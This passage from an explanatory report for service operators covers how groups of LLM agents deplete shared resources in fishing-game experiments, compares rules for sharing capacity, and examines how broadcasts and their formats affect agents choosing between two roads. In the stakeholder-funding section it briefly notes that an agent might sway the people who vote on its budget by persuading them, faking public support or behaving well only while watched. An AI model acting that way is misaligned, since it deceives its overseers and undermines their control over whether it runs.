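The contrast is sharpest for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose groups survived intact in all five runs when fish were plentiful and in none when they were scarce. These agents could talk, yet the pattern resembles the one in the energy experiment, so the ban on communication there probably does not fully explain the drained reserves.

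Rehm's results also show that a stock can run out even when the ratio is below 1. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the plentiful lake in 2.6 rounds on average, because nothing stopped them from catching far more than they needed. With groups of Mistral Large 3, the lake always lasted, but only 1.6 of the five agents survived on average, because the others failed to catch enough to live on.

The description of the resource also affects how long it lasts. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without communication, using five copies of a Qwen3.5 model. With ordinary reasoning instructions, the fishery lasted an average of 46.5 percent of the 12 rounds and the river 11.7 percent, although the arithmetic is the same. When the instructions told the agents to work out from the situation how the group should divide the resource, the average across all three settings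 rose from 26.5 to 85.2 percent. An operator therefore can't treat a model's score in a fishing game as a fixed property of the model.

Most of these tests also make the resource more predictable than a real one. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant that multiplied the remaining stock each cycle by a random number between one and three. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents without a leader lasted about two cycles out of six, and none reached the end. GPT-4o is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the set-up is still useful because a stock may barely regrow in some rounds. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that the original GovSim also simplified the agents by giving them all the same role and the same right to extract. Five organisations sharing a stock may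 have very different needs.

### What an operator can infer

If the ratio is above 1, demand is too high, and the operator should expect agents with instructions like these to deplete the stock unless something makes them cut back. In the experiments, several recent models often failed to do so in time. If the ratio is below 1, the operator still has to check how much agents are able to take, which may be much more than they need. Quotas can limit them to what they need.

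The operator can't use the experiments to predict when its own stock will run out. Instead, it can put its own r, K and demand into the logistic rule, and then run any trial well past the round in which the stock should fall below half. It also can't use the experiments to choose which model to buy, because the samples are too small and the rankings too unstable. The experiments used groups of four or five agents, so they don't show how a hundred agents with different owners would behave.

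The operator should also aim below the maximum sustainable yield. Agents that take exactly 100 units a round from the hypothetical stock can hold it at 500, but after one bad round the same take would push it slowly towards zero. If they take 90, the stock settles at about 658 and can recover from any level above about 342, which leaves a margin of more than 300 units.

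## Choosing a rule for sharing out capacity

When agents request more capacity than the operator can supply, the operator has to decide whose requests to serve. A poor sharing rule can leave some capacity idle or encourage agents to ask for more than they need.

Suppose each agent in the hypothetical service can now send several requests a minute, and the five organisations (A to E) want to send 30, 20, 10, 8 and 4. That makes 72 in total, so 12 requests each minute will have to wait or fail whatever the operator does. The table compares three rules, ignoring any capacity that refusals use up.

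| Organisation | Requests wanted | First come, first served (average) | Fixed quota of 12 | Max-min fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | 12 | 19 |
| B | 20 | 16.7 | 12 | 19 |
| C | 10 | 8.3 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 8 | 6.7 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 72 | 60 | 46 | 60 |

The same rules work for a depletable stock, but the operator should share out only what the stock can safely replace each round, which was 90 units in the earlier example.

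### First come, first served

Under this rule the operator serves requests in the order they arrive until capacity runs out. The operator doesn't need to know anything about the agents, so services often use this rule by default. If the 72 requests arrive in random order, each organisation gets, on average, five-sixths of what it wanted.

Requests from software rarely arrive in random order. If A's agents send all 30 requests at the start of the minute, all 30 succeed, and the other organisations have 42 requests for the remaining 30 places. They now have a reason to send early too, and soon most of the minute's traffic arrives in the first second. The rule favours agents with fast connections and agents that send more requests than they need.

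### Lotteries

A lottery removes the advantage of speed. The operator collects the requests that arrive in a set period and randomly picks as many as it can serve. This fills exactly 60 places whenever at least 60 requests arrive, which agents making their own random choices can't guarantee. However, every agent has to wait for the central draw.

The operator also has to decide who gets a ticket. If every request gets one, agents can improve their chances by sending more requests. If A entered 60 requests when it needed 30, it would win about 35 places on average, five more than it could use, and the other four organisations would share 25 instead of 35. Giving each organisation one ticket prevents this, but it gives E, with four requests, the same chance as A, with 30.

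A lottery also ignores how much each request matters. It is easiest to defend when users with similar claims want something the operator can't divide, such as a single slot on a laboratory instrument.

### Quotas and the token bucket

A quota limits how much one agent or deployer may use in a period. Operators often enforce it with a token bucket, a counter for each user that gains tokens at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request uses one token, and the operator refuses or delays requests from a user who has none left. If the bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r a minute, the user can make at most b + rt requests in t minutes.

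The refill rate controls average use, and the bucket size controls bursts. Suppose each organisation gains 12 tokens a minute, a fifth of capacity, and can store 24. An organisation with a full bucket can then send 36 requests in one minute, which suits irregular work. But if all five start the hour with full buckets, they can send 180 requests in the first minute, three times what the service can handle. Smaller buckets would limit the surge but would also block harmless bursts. To choose a bucket size, the operator therefore needs the earlier estimate of how often its users are busy at the same time.

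Fixed quotas can also leave capacity idle. If no organisation has saved any tokens, a quota of 12 leaves 14 places empty while A and B still have 26 requests waiting. Quotas totalling more than 60 would fill those places but could overload the service when every organisation was busy.

To run a quota, the operator only has to count each user's requests and recognise returning users. Quotas favour small users, who rarely reach the limit. A large user can get round the limit by registering again under another name.

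### arXiv's cap on submissions

A recent quota at arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, protects human attention. Researchers post papers there before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check each submission. Boboris explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that before AI tools spread, people faced a practical limit on how fast they could produce papers, and moderators restricted the few who went well above it. Monthly submissions then roughly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that last month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

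On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out how authors should use AI. The cap is also meant to share the moderators' time more fairly. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks.

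In October, the first month of its author cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions still rose 4.4 percent from September, compared with average growth of about 2.8 percent a month over the previous two years.

The cap may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and a single month can be unusual. The total is also a poor measure of whether moderators' time is shared more fairly, since prolific submitters may have sent fewer papers while more people sent one or two. To find out, arXiv would have to compare papers per submitter, the rejection rate and authors' waiting times before and after the cap.

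The cap counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out that a paper mill (a business that mass-produces papers) could do the same. Creating new submitters is harder, because since January arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, as Gault reports.

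Avasthi also objects that the cap restricts everyone when only a few authors cause the strain. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, so an author can lose half the month's allowance because of a moderator's judgement. Moderators spend time on the papers they reject, which is a reason to count them even though it seems harsh. Similarly, if a server uses capacity to refuse requests, its operator has a reason to count refused requests against a quota.

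### Max-min fair shares

Max-min fairness avoids the idle places that fixed quotas leave. The operator raises everyone's share together, stops raising a user's share once that user has all it wants, and continues until capacity runs out. In the example, an equal split would be 12 each. C, D and E want only 10, 8 and 4, so they get those amounts in full. A and B split the remaining 38 places and get 19 each. The result is fair in the sense that nobody could get more without taking from someone who has the same amount or less.

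The operator can keep a separate queue for each organisation and serve a request from each in turn, skipping any empty queue. This way, it doesn't have to ask the organisations what they want.

An agent gains nothing by exaggerating its demand under this rule, which removes most of the reason for sending surplus requests. If A asked for 300 requests, it would still get 19, whereas it would get about 53 on average under first come, first served. If C asked for 20 when it needed 10, it would get 16 and have no use for six of them.

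The weakness is that one user can gain places by registering as several. Suppose A registers as two users that want 15 requests each. C, D and E still get 22 places between them, but the remaining 38 are now split three ways, at about 12.7 each. A's total rises from 19 to about 25.3, and B's falls from 19 to about 12.7. If A registers as three users wanting 10 each, it gets 28.8, and C begins to lose places as well.

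An operator could deliberately produce the 25.3 by giving A double weight, perhaps because A pays twice as much. If A splits its account, it gets the same advantage without paying more. The problem is worse if the operator counts agents as users, because a deployer can start another copy of an agent very easily. Max-min fairness therefore works best when the operator can tie every request to a responsible deployer, which is the purpose of an agent identifier. Even then, the operator needs a policy on subsidiaries, which may be separate companies with a real need for separate accounts.

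### Priority classes

With priority classes, the operator sorts requests by importance and serves the most important first. If 20 of the 72 requests are urgent, all 20 succeed, and the other 52 compete for the remaining 40 places. This suits a service that handles both hospital alerts and routine reports, since none of the rules above distinguishes between them.

The operator has to know which requests are urgent, and usually only the deployer knows that. If the deployers label all 72 requests urgent, the classes make no difference. The operator can audit the labels, charge more for urgent requests or let each deployer label only a few requests urgent per minute. A limit forces each deployer to choose among its own requests, but doesn't show the operator which deployer's urgent request matters most.

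A long run of urgent requests can also shut out everything else. The operator can prevent this by reserving some capacity, perhaps ten of the 60 places, for ordinary work.

### Auctions and congestion prices

Charging money gives deployers a reason to reveal how much a request is worth to them. In a uniform-price auction, each deployer states how many requests it wants and the most it will pay for each. The operator accepts the highest bids until capacity runs out, and every winner pays the same price per request, which in this version is the highest refused bid. The table applies this to the same demands, with invented bids.

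| Organisation | Requests wanted | Bid per request | Requests won | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 6 cents | 8 | 16 cents |
| B | 20 | 5 cents | 20 | 40 cents |
| C | 10 | 3 cents | 10 | 20 cents |
| A | 30 | 2 cents | 22 | 44 cents |
| E | 4 | 1 cent | 0 | 0 |

D, B and C win everything they want, and A wins the last 22 places. The highest refused bid is A's offer of 2 cents for its other eight requests, so everyone pays 2 cents.

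If the bids match what the requests are worth, the auction serves requests worth 222 cents in total. Max-min fairness would serve requests worth 215 cents, only about 3 percent less. Economists call this loss the price of fairness. The loss would be much larger if one organisation valued its requests far more than the others valued theirs.

A gains nothing by splitting its account in this auction, because both accounts pay for what they win. But A can gain by asking for less. If it requests only 22 places, it still wins all 22, and E's 1 cent becomes the highest refused bid. A then pays 22 cents, half what it paid before, and the operator's income falls from 120 cents to 60. A large organisation can make this calculation if it can guess the other bids, and bidding agents that learn from past prices may get good at it.

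The more basic objection is that a bid reflects wealth as well as need. E might be a small charity whose four requests matter more than anything A is doing, but the operator would see only that E offered less.

A congestion price is simpler for agents, because the operator posts a price and raises it when demand is high. This gives agents that can wait a reason to move their work to a quieter time. A quota on each minute's use does the same, but less flexibly. To set the price, the operator has to know how demand will respond. With the bids above, a price of 1.5 cents would bring 68 requests and overload the service, while 2.5 cents would bring only 38. No price between them brings exactly 60, because all 30 of A's requests have the same value. Agents that follow the same rule are likely to cause similar jumps in demand.

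The response can also change over time. In Polenakis and colleagues' version of the El Farol bar, the bar predicts attendance from past behaviour and offers discounts on a standard price. Customers learn from prices and crowds, so the bar is adjusting its prices to behaviour that keeps changing.

Their bar also aims to maximise long-run profit, subject to limits on crowding and a minimum number of customers. An operator with that aim may prefer to leave some capacity unused. With the bids in the table, a posted price of 5 cents would sell only 28 requests but bring in 140 cents, more than the auction earned from all 60. Deployers should therefore ask for a rule that ties the price to congestion, especially if they have no alternative service.

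### Credits with equal starting budgets

An operator can keep the advantages of an auction without favouring the rich by giving everyone the same number of credits to bid with. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents in general. Each user would receive an equal amount of a currency made for agents, and their agent would spend it on shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority slots.

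The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair distribution of resources. A distribution passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. If it passes, the differences between what people have reflect what they wanted, since they all had the same amount to spend.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that such markets could settle conflicts between agents whose users want different things. No central planner would have to know everyone's preferences, because the bids would show how strongly each user wanted something. In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for credits, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more. A separate currency might also help keep a crash among fast-trading agents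 from spreading to the ordinary economy.

For a single service, equal budgets produce the same split as max-min fairness unless users can save their credits or spend them elsewhere. Suppose each of the five organisations gets 38 credits that expire at the end of the minute. At a price of two credits a request, A and B can each afford 19 requests, while C, D and E buy all they need. The result is 19, 19, 10, 8 and 4 again. If the credits don't expire, C can save its remaining 18 for a minute when it needs more than ten requests. The operator then has to watch for everyone saving for the same busy hour.

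Equal budgets don't remove every advantage. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better or get more out of the same resources. They cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. An operator could reduce the bidding advantage by keeping the auction simple or giving every user the same bidding software, but it can't stop a better agent from doing more with the requests it wins.

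Wealth can also become an advantage again if users can buy credits. Tomašev and colleagues think agents' currencies might be exchangeable for ordinary money, provided regulation keeps the exchange from defeating the currencies' purpose. If A could buy the other organisations' credits, it could outbid them much as it could in a money auction, although the sellers would be paid. People without agents would be left out, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that these people would need some other form of representation. Credits are also as vulnerable to split accounts as fair shares are. If A registers twice and receives two budgets, it again gets 25.3 requests.

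### Letting stakeholders fund an agent or withhold its budget

The rules so far share capacity among agents without asking whether a particular agent should be running. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that the people an agent affects should decide how much computing power it gets. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency to opposite sides, and a formula turns each side's contributions (c₁, c₂ and so on) into a score:

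score = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters contribute 4 units each, 20 in total, and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters' score is (5 × √4)², or 100, and the opponent's is 36.

The agent gets a budget if the supporters' score reaches a minimum and exceeds the opponents' score by a set margin. The margin for starting an agent is at least as large as the margin for keeping it running, so that small changes in support don't switch it on and off. The budget grows with the margin, up to a ceiling that depends on safety evaluations and that no contribution can raise. The budget takes the form of a signed licence, and the hardware stops running the agent when the licence runs out.

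Chandra and colleagues assume that another system has verified that each contributor is a different person, and the scheme depends heavily on that check. If the opponent in the example could register as three people contributing 12 units each, the opposing score would rise from 36 to 108, and the agent would get nothing.

They expect the scheme to work best where the affected community has clear boundaries and its members disagree, the agent's effects are reversible and depend on computing power, and someone can check the results. Agents that allocate electricity on a local grid or run a shared scientific computing facility are strong candidates. They rule out general consumer chatbots, which have no bounded community, and personal assistants, which serve one person. They also exclude weapons and other uses with irreversible effects, where safety limits should decide, and adversarial trading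 agents, which have no legitimate group of voters. The scheme's compensation for harm fails where the harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed.

The main open problem is that an agent might influence the people who vote on its budget. It could persuade them, fake public support, or behave well only while they are paying attention. The mathematical results also assume that everyone knows how much the others value the agent. They cover only one agent at a time, so an operator with 100 agents would need another rule to divide 60 requests among the agents that stakeholders had approved.

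### Matching the rule to the situation

Many services will need more than one of these rules. An operator could use token buckets to limit bursts, share what remains by max-min fairness and reserve a few places for urgent requests. For a service like the example, with five known organisations and demand that changes every minute, max-min fair shares are a sensible starting point because they require no payments and leave no capacity idle while requests are waiting. Money or credits become more useful when requests differ more in value.

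| Situation | Suitable rule | What the operator must know | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity rarely runs short | First come, first served | Only the order of arrival | Send early and send more |
| Similar claims to something indivisible | Lottery | Who is entitled to a ticket | Obtain extra tickets |
| Known users, and a need to limit each one's bursts | Quota with a token bucket | Each user's past requests | Register again |
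| Known deployers whose demand keeps changing | Max-min fair shares | Which requests belong to which deployer | Split one account into several |
| Some requests are far more urgent | Priority classes with a reserve for ordinary work | Which requests are really urgent | Label everything urgent |
| Much of the work can wait, and users can pay | Congestion price | How demand responds to price | Hold back requests to lower the price |
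| The value of requests varies widely, and users have similar means | Uniform-price auction | The bids | Ask for less to lower the price |
| The same users return often, and their wealth differs | Credits with equal budgets | Who is entitled to a budget | Open extra accounts or buy credits |
| A bounded community disagrees about whether an agent should run | Stakeholder funding | Who is affected, and that each contributor is a different person | Manipulate the voters or vote under several names |

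## Deciding what to tell the agents

Under any sharing rule, agents also respond to what they learn about the service from a status page, an error message or a report of recent demand. A broadcast is a single message about the resource sent to many agents. Even an accurate broadcast can make a group do worse, because the agents change the situation when they act on it.

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical service reports the previous minute's demand, and each of the 100 agents sends a request only if that figure was below 60. After a quiet minute, all 100 send requests, and 40 fail. The operator then reports demand of 100, so no agent sends a request in the next minute, and 60 places go unused. The reports are accurate and demand averages only 50 requests a minute, but the service completes an average of 30, half its capacity.

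### Old reports and herds

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models servers with a shared noticeboard that shows how many tasks are waiting at each. Tasks arrive at random, and each one picks a server. Joining the shortest queue works very well when the board is up to date. But if the board updates only at intervals, every task that arrives between two updates goes to the same few servers, which build up long queues while others empty. With 100 servers at 90 percent of capacity, joining the shortest queue is worse than picking a server at random even when the updates are only slightly too far apart.

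Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to a supermarket announcing that "Aisle 7 is now open", after which Aisle 7 often has the longest queue. The designers of TranSend, a real system that updated its load figures periodically, saw "rapid oscillations in queue lengths".

One simple remedy is for each task to look at two servers picked at random and join the one with the shorter posted queue. Suppose 10 of the 100 servers appear empty and 900 tasks arrive before the next update. If every task goes to a server that appears empty, each of the ten gets about 90 tasks. If every task compares two random servers, at least one of the pair appears empty about 19 percent of the time, so each of the ten gets about 17. Empty servers should get more than the average of nine, and 17 doesn't overload them. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, this rule beat the alternatives over a wide range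 of update intervals, but picking a server at random did better when the posted queue lengths were very old.

He also found that queues became much shorter when each task saw a report of a different, random age, because tasks that arrived together no longer all made the same choice. A third remedy is to add each new task to the board as soon as it picks a server, without waiting for the next update. TranSend's designers fixed their oscillations in essentially this way.

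Operators of large services can't expect to avoid all old information. *Balanced allocation* (2026) points out that software that spreads requests across servers worldwide can't have perfect information about every server. Unlike Mitzenmacher's tasks, which follow a fixed rule, an AI agent may also try to guess how other agents will respond to the same report.

### How learning about a road can make a journey longer

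Even complete, current information can do harm. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that drivers who learn about an extra road can end up with longer journeys. The name comes from Braess's paradox, in which building a new road slows everyone down.

In one of their examples, drivers can take Road 5 straight to their destination or go through a midpoint, which they reach by Road 1 or Road 2 and leave by Road 3 or Road 4. With x units of traffic, Road 1 takes x/2 to drive, Road 2 takes x + 0.75, Road 3 takes 4x/3, Road 4 always takes 2 and Road 5 takes x. The first group of drivers, with 3.25 units of traffic, knows Roads 2, 3 and 5. The second group, with 1 unit, knows Roads 1, 4 and 5. The first group then learns about Road 1.

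| Route | Traffic before | Time before | Traffic after | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Roads 1 and 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Roads 1 and 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Road 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The new route looks faster, because at the old traffic levels it would take 1.5 when every other route takes 2.5. Part of the first group switches to it, which slows Road 1. The second group then leaves Road 1 for Road 5, which more than half of the first group still uses. Every journey now takes 10 percent longer, including those of the drivers who received the information.

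Whether this can happen depends on the network's layout. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that it can't if the network consists of sections joined end to end and every route through a section includes a road that no other route uses. They think few real road networks meet this condition. A choice among several similar servers does meet it. But if agents can finish a job either with one all-in-one service or by combining two others, with several options for each, they face a network like the one in the example.

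*The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection to the Price of Anarchy* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020) shows that the price of anarchy limits how much an operator can gain by choosing what to tell users. The price of anarchy is the total cost when users settle into their worst equilibrium, divided by the lowest possible total cost. If this ratio is 1.2, giving users full information leads to a total cost at most 1.2 times that of any other way of informing them, including private messages to each one. In some games, private messages achieve this maximum gain over the best public message.

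Both results assume that users settle into an equilibrium. With two identical roads, the equilibrium is a nearly even split, which is also close to the best possible outcome. In theory, then, the wording of a traffic report should hardly matter.

### The two-road experiment

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this case with AI agents. Each simulated morning, 50 agents chose between two identical roads. A road chosen by n agents took 20 + 80n/50 minutes, which is 60 minutes for an even split and 100 if everyone takes the same road. The agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned off. Each received the rules, its own road choices and travel times from the past five days, and instructions to consider how the others might react to the same information.

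The researchers compared four levels of broadcast, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

| Broadcast | Average journey | Agents changing road each day | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 99% | The crowd moved from one road to the other every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | 66% | The swings became smaller |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | 71% | The roads stayed near balance |
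| The same tip, plus a warning | 95 minutes | 7% | About 96% of agents stayed on one road |

The agents read a one-sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and move to the named road, which might then become congested. Most agents therefore avoided that road, and it stayed nearly empty. The next day's tip named it again, with the same warning. The researchers continued all ten of these runs to round 100, and none recovered.

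A typical split was 47 agents on one road and three on the other. The journey on the crowded road then took 20 + 80 × 47/50, or 95.2 minutes. If one of the 47 had ignored the warning and joined the three on the other road, its journey would have taken 20 + 80 × 4/50, or 26.4 minutes, saving it almost 69 minutes.

An agent that switched roads here would have helped both itself and the group, whereas Hardin's herders gain by harming the group. The 46 agents left on the crowded road would each have saved 1.6 minutes, and the three already on the other road would each have lost 1.6. The agents also had evidence that the other road was quick. In runs with 20 agents, the few that had a fast journey on it went back to the crowded road the next day.

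Ezaki and colleagues found that 89 percent of the reasons agents gave in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations fit the pattern, but they may not describe how the model reached its choices.

### Separating steady bias from variation

Ezaki and colleagues derive a formula that helps explain why each broadcast failed or worked. If p is the share of agents on one road, the average journey that day is

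p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²]

Because p² + (1 − p)² equals 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)², this simplifies to

average journey = 60 + 160(p − 1/2)²

Next, let f be the share of agents that choose whichever road was less crowded the day before. That share is either p or 1 − p, and both are the same distance from 1/2, so f can replace p. The average of a squared distance equals the square of the average distance plus the variance. Over many days, therefore,

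average journey = 60 + 160(average f − 1/2)² + 160 × (variance of f)

The second term is the loss caused by a steady bias towards or away from the road that was quieter yesterday. The third is the loss caused by day-to-day variation in that response.

| Broadcast | Average f | Minutes lost to steady bias | Minutes lost to variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 34.1 | 0.1 |
| Travel times | 0.69 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
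| Tip | 0.54 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Tip and warning | 0.04 | 34.1 | 0.2 |

With no broadcast, nearly all the agents chose the road that had been quieter the day before, and with the warning, nearly all avoided it. Both biases added the same amount of travel time. The tip worked because it happened to leave this model almost evenly divided. Even then, the variation added about five times the 0.8 minutes it would have added if 50 agents had each flipped a coin.

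A steady bias calls for a different message. Variation around a balanced average means the agents still move together too much, and a new message may not fix that.

### Warning only some agents

The warning was useful when only a minority received it. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues gave it to some agents and told the rest the previous day's travel times.

| Agents warned, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
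|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average journey (minutes) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

About 70 percent of agents that saw the travel times chose yesterday's quieter road, compared with about 4 percent of those that saw the warning. If 30 percent of agents receive the warning, the two biases cancel out and close to half of all agents choose that road. In groups of 50, the best result, 63.5 minutes, came with 12 warned agents.

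The calculation gives the right proportion of agents to warn but underestimates the imbalance between the roads. With 12 of 50 agents warned, the roads were on average about 13 percentage points from an even split, compared with the predicted four. Sending everyone the plain tip was much simpler and almost as good, at 64 minutes.

### Changing the message

Agents responded at once when the researchers changed the broadcast mid-run. After 30 rounds of the tip and warning, they switched five groups to plain travel times. In the next round, 96 to 100 percent of agents rushed to the road they had been avoiding, so the average journey still took 94 to 100 minutes. It fell to 67 to 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50. An operator who corrects a bad message should therefore expect a similar rush in the first round afterward, and might avoid it by sending the new message to a few agents at a time.

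Small changes in content also had large effects. Adding the previous day's travel times to the plain tip raised the average journey from 64 to 80 minutes, because 82 percent of agents now followed the tip. Adding the same figures to the warning reduced the average from 95 to 86 minutes. One rewording of the warning had the same effect as the original, while another reduced the average to 83 minutes.

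Whether more information helps can depend on the agents, even when the roads are the same. Broadcasting travel times helped the GPT agents but slowed a group of simple programs that learned to favour whichever road had been faster. Those programs averaged 61 minutes without the broadcast and 91 with it.

### Other models and reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the last two broadcasts with other models and settings. The table gives means over five runs. They counted a run as frozen if the average split was at least as uneven as 75:25, no more than 20 percent of agents changed roads each day, and the same road stayed busier for at least ten rounds in a row.

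| Model | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) | Frozen runs with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 of 5 |
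| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 |

The number of frozen runs makes Claude and Gemini look better than they were. Only about a quarter of their agents followed the plain tip, so the warning could do less harm. Three of the five Claude runs fell outside the definition of frozen only because slightly more than 20 percent of agents changed road each day.

Reasoning reduced the harm from the warning in GPT-5.4 mini, although medium effort did worse than low. In the newer GPT-6 Luna, reasoning had the opposite effect. At its default setting of medium reasoning, even the plain tip froze all five runs. An operator who chose the tip because it worked well with GPT-5.4 mini would have seen the average journey get almost half an hour longer after its users upgraded.

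### People, and groups of people and agents

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online to play the game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter journeys. They averaged 62.0 minutes when given the travel times and 61.8 when given the tip and warning, about the same as 20 players choosing by coin flip. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

The results suggest that people did well as a group partly because they differed from one another. On average they followed the tip about half the time, but some nearly always followed it and others nearly always avoided it. They kept to those habits throughout the game. Of 100 GPT agents that received the warning, 98 followed the tip less than 10 percent of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because only the agents were instructed to think about how others would react.

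Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, in eight groups of each type. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Group | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people and 5 agents | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 people and 10 agents | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
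| 5 people and 15 agents | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The agents kept avoiding the road that the tip recommended, and people learned to take it. In groups with 15 agents, people followed the tip 91 percent of the time. They may have learned simply by repeating choices that had gone well, since they were poor at judging how many agents there were. When 25 percent of the players were agents, people guessed 63 percent on average.

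The group average doesn't show whose journeys took longer. Groups with 15 agents and five people averaged 71 minutes, which looks much better than the 96 minutes for all-agent groups. But if all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The average is even more misleading for groups with ten of each, because it is within two minutes of the best possible even though agents take nine minutes longer than people. If owners were worse off when their agents' journeys took longer, delegating the choice of road would have been a mistake.

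In all eight sets of groups, the split became more uneven as the number of agents rose from 5 to 15. Some sets shared recruitment sessions, so the eight tests aren't fully independent.

### How the format of a description matters

In August 2026 the same researchers published *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), which varied how agents received information. They placed 17 agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own, then moved forward, moved back or stayed. The agents had no goal and no instruction to line up.

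All three descriptions came from the same data. One summarised it in six numbers, which leaves out fine detail. The other two were histograms listing the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, with one labelling each section by its centre and the other by its range. The table shows how many of six runs ended with the agents closely aligned.

| Description | GPT-5.4 mini, small moves | GPT-5.4 mini, larger moves | Claude, small moves | Claude, larger moves |
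|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-number summary | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Histogram with centres | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Histogram with ranges | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The format that always aligned the GPT agents never aligned the Claude agents. On a shared server, where alignment means that all the agents send requests at once, an operator couldn't pick one of these formats as safe for both.

The summary and the histograms differ in content as well as layout, so these runs don't show that layout alone can synchronise a group. A separate test changed only how the same six numbers appeared. Putting them in a table changed some of GPT's choices, and surrounding them with irrelevant text changed many more. That test measured single responses, and nobody has yet run it with a whole group.

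*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) compared eight ways of telling agents about past rounds of a routing game. Agents behaved more steadily, and closer to equilibrium, when they received a summary instead of the full transcript. Telling them how much better the best route would have been also helped, as did leaving out what other agents had done. The last finding seems to conflict with the two-road experiment, where agents that knew only their own history swung back and forth the most. The paper offers good formats to try, but the operator still has to test them.

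### Choosing content, recipients, timing and format

The operator should first measure what the agents do without any broadcast, since some groups may already share the service well. It can then add one piece of information at a time, starting with facts that agents need to act, such as which servers are working. Forecasts of what other agents will do should come last, if at all. The operator should also be careful about broadcasting recent request counts, because they synchronised demand in a two-server test described in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026).

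If every message produces a steady bias, the operator can send different messages to different agents. Suppose 80 percent of agents send a request after seeing one message and 30 percent after seeing another, and the operator wants 50 requests from its 100 agents. It should send the second message to 60 percent of them, since (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. The 40 agents that see the first message then send about 32 requests, and the other 60 send about 18. The operator should check the result with both messages in use, because the two-road groups varied more than this kind of calculation predicted. It should also rotate the messages so that the same organisation's agents don't always hold back, and tell deployers about the rotation.

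To address timing, the operator can send updates more often, count requests that have arrived since the last update, or send reports to different agents at different times. Frequent updates alone may not be enough if agents act faster than the reports arrive. The operator should introduce any new version of a message gradually.

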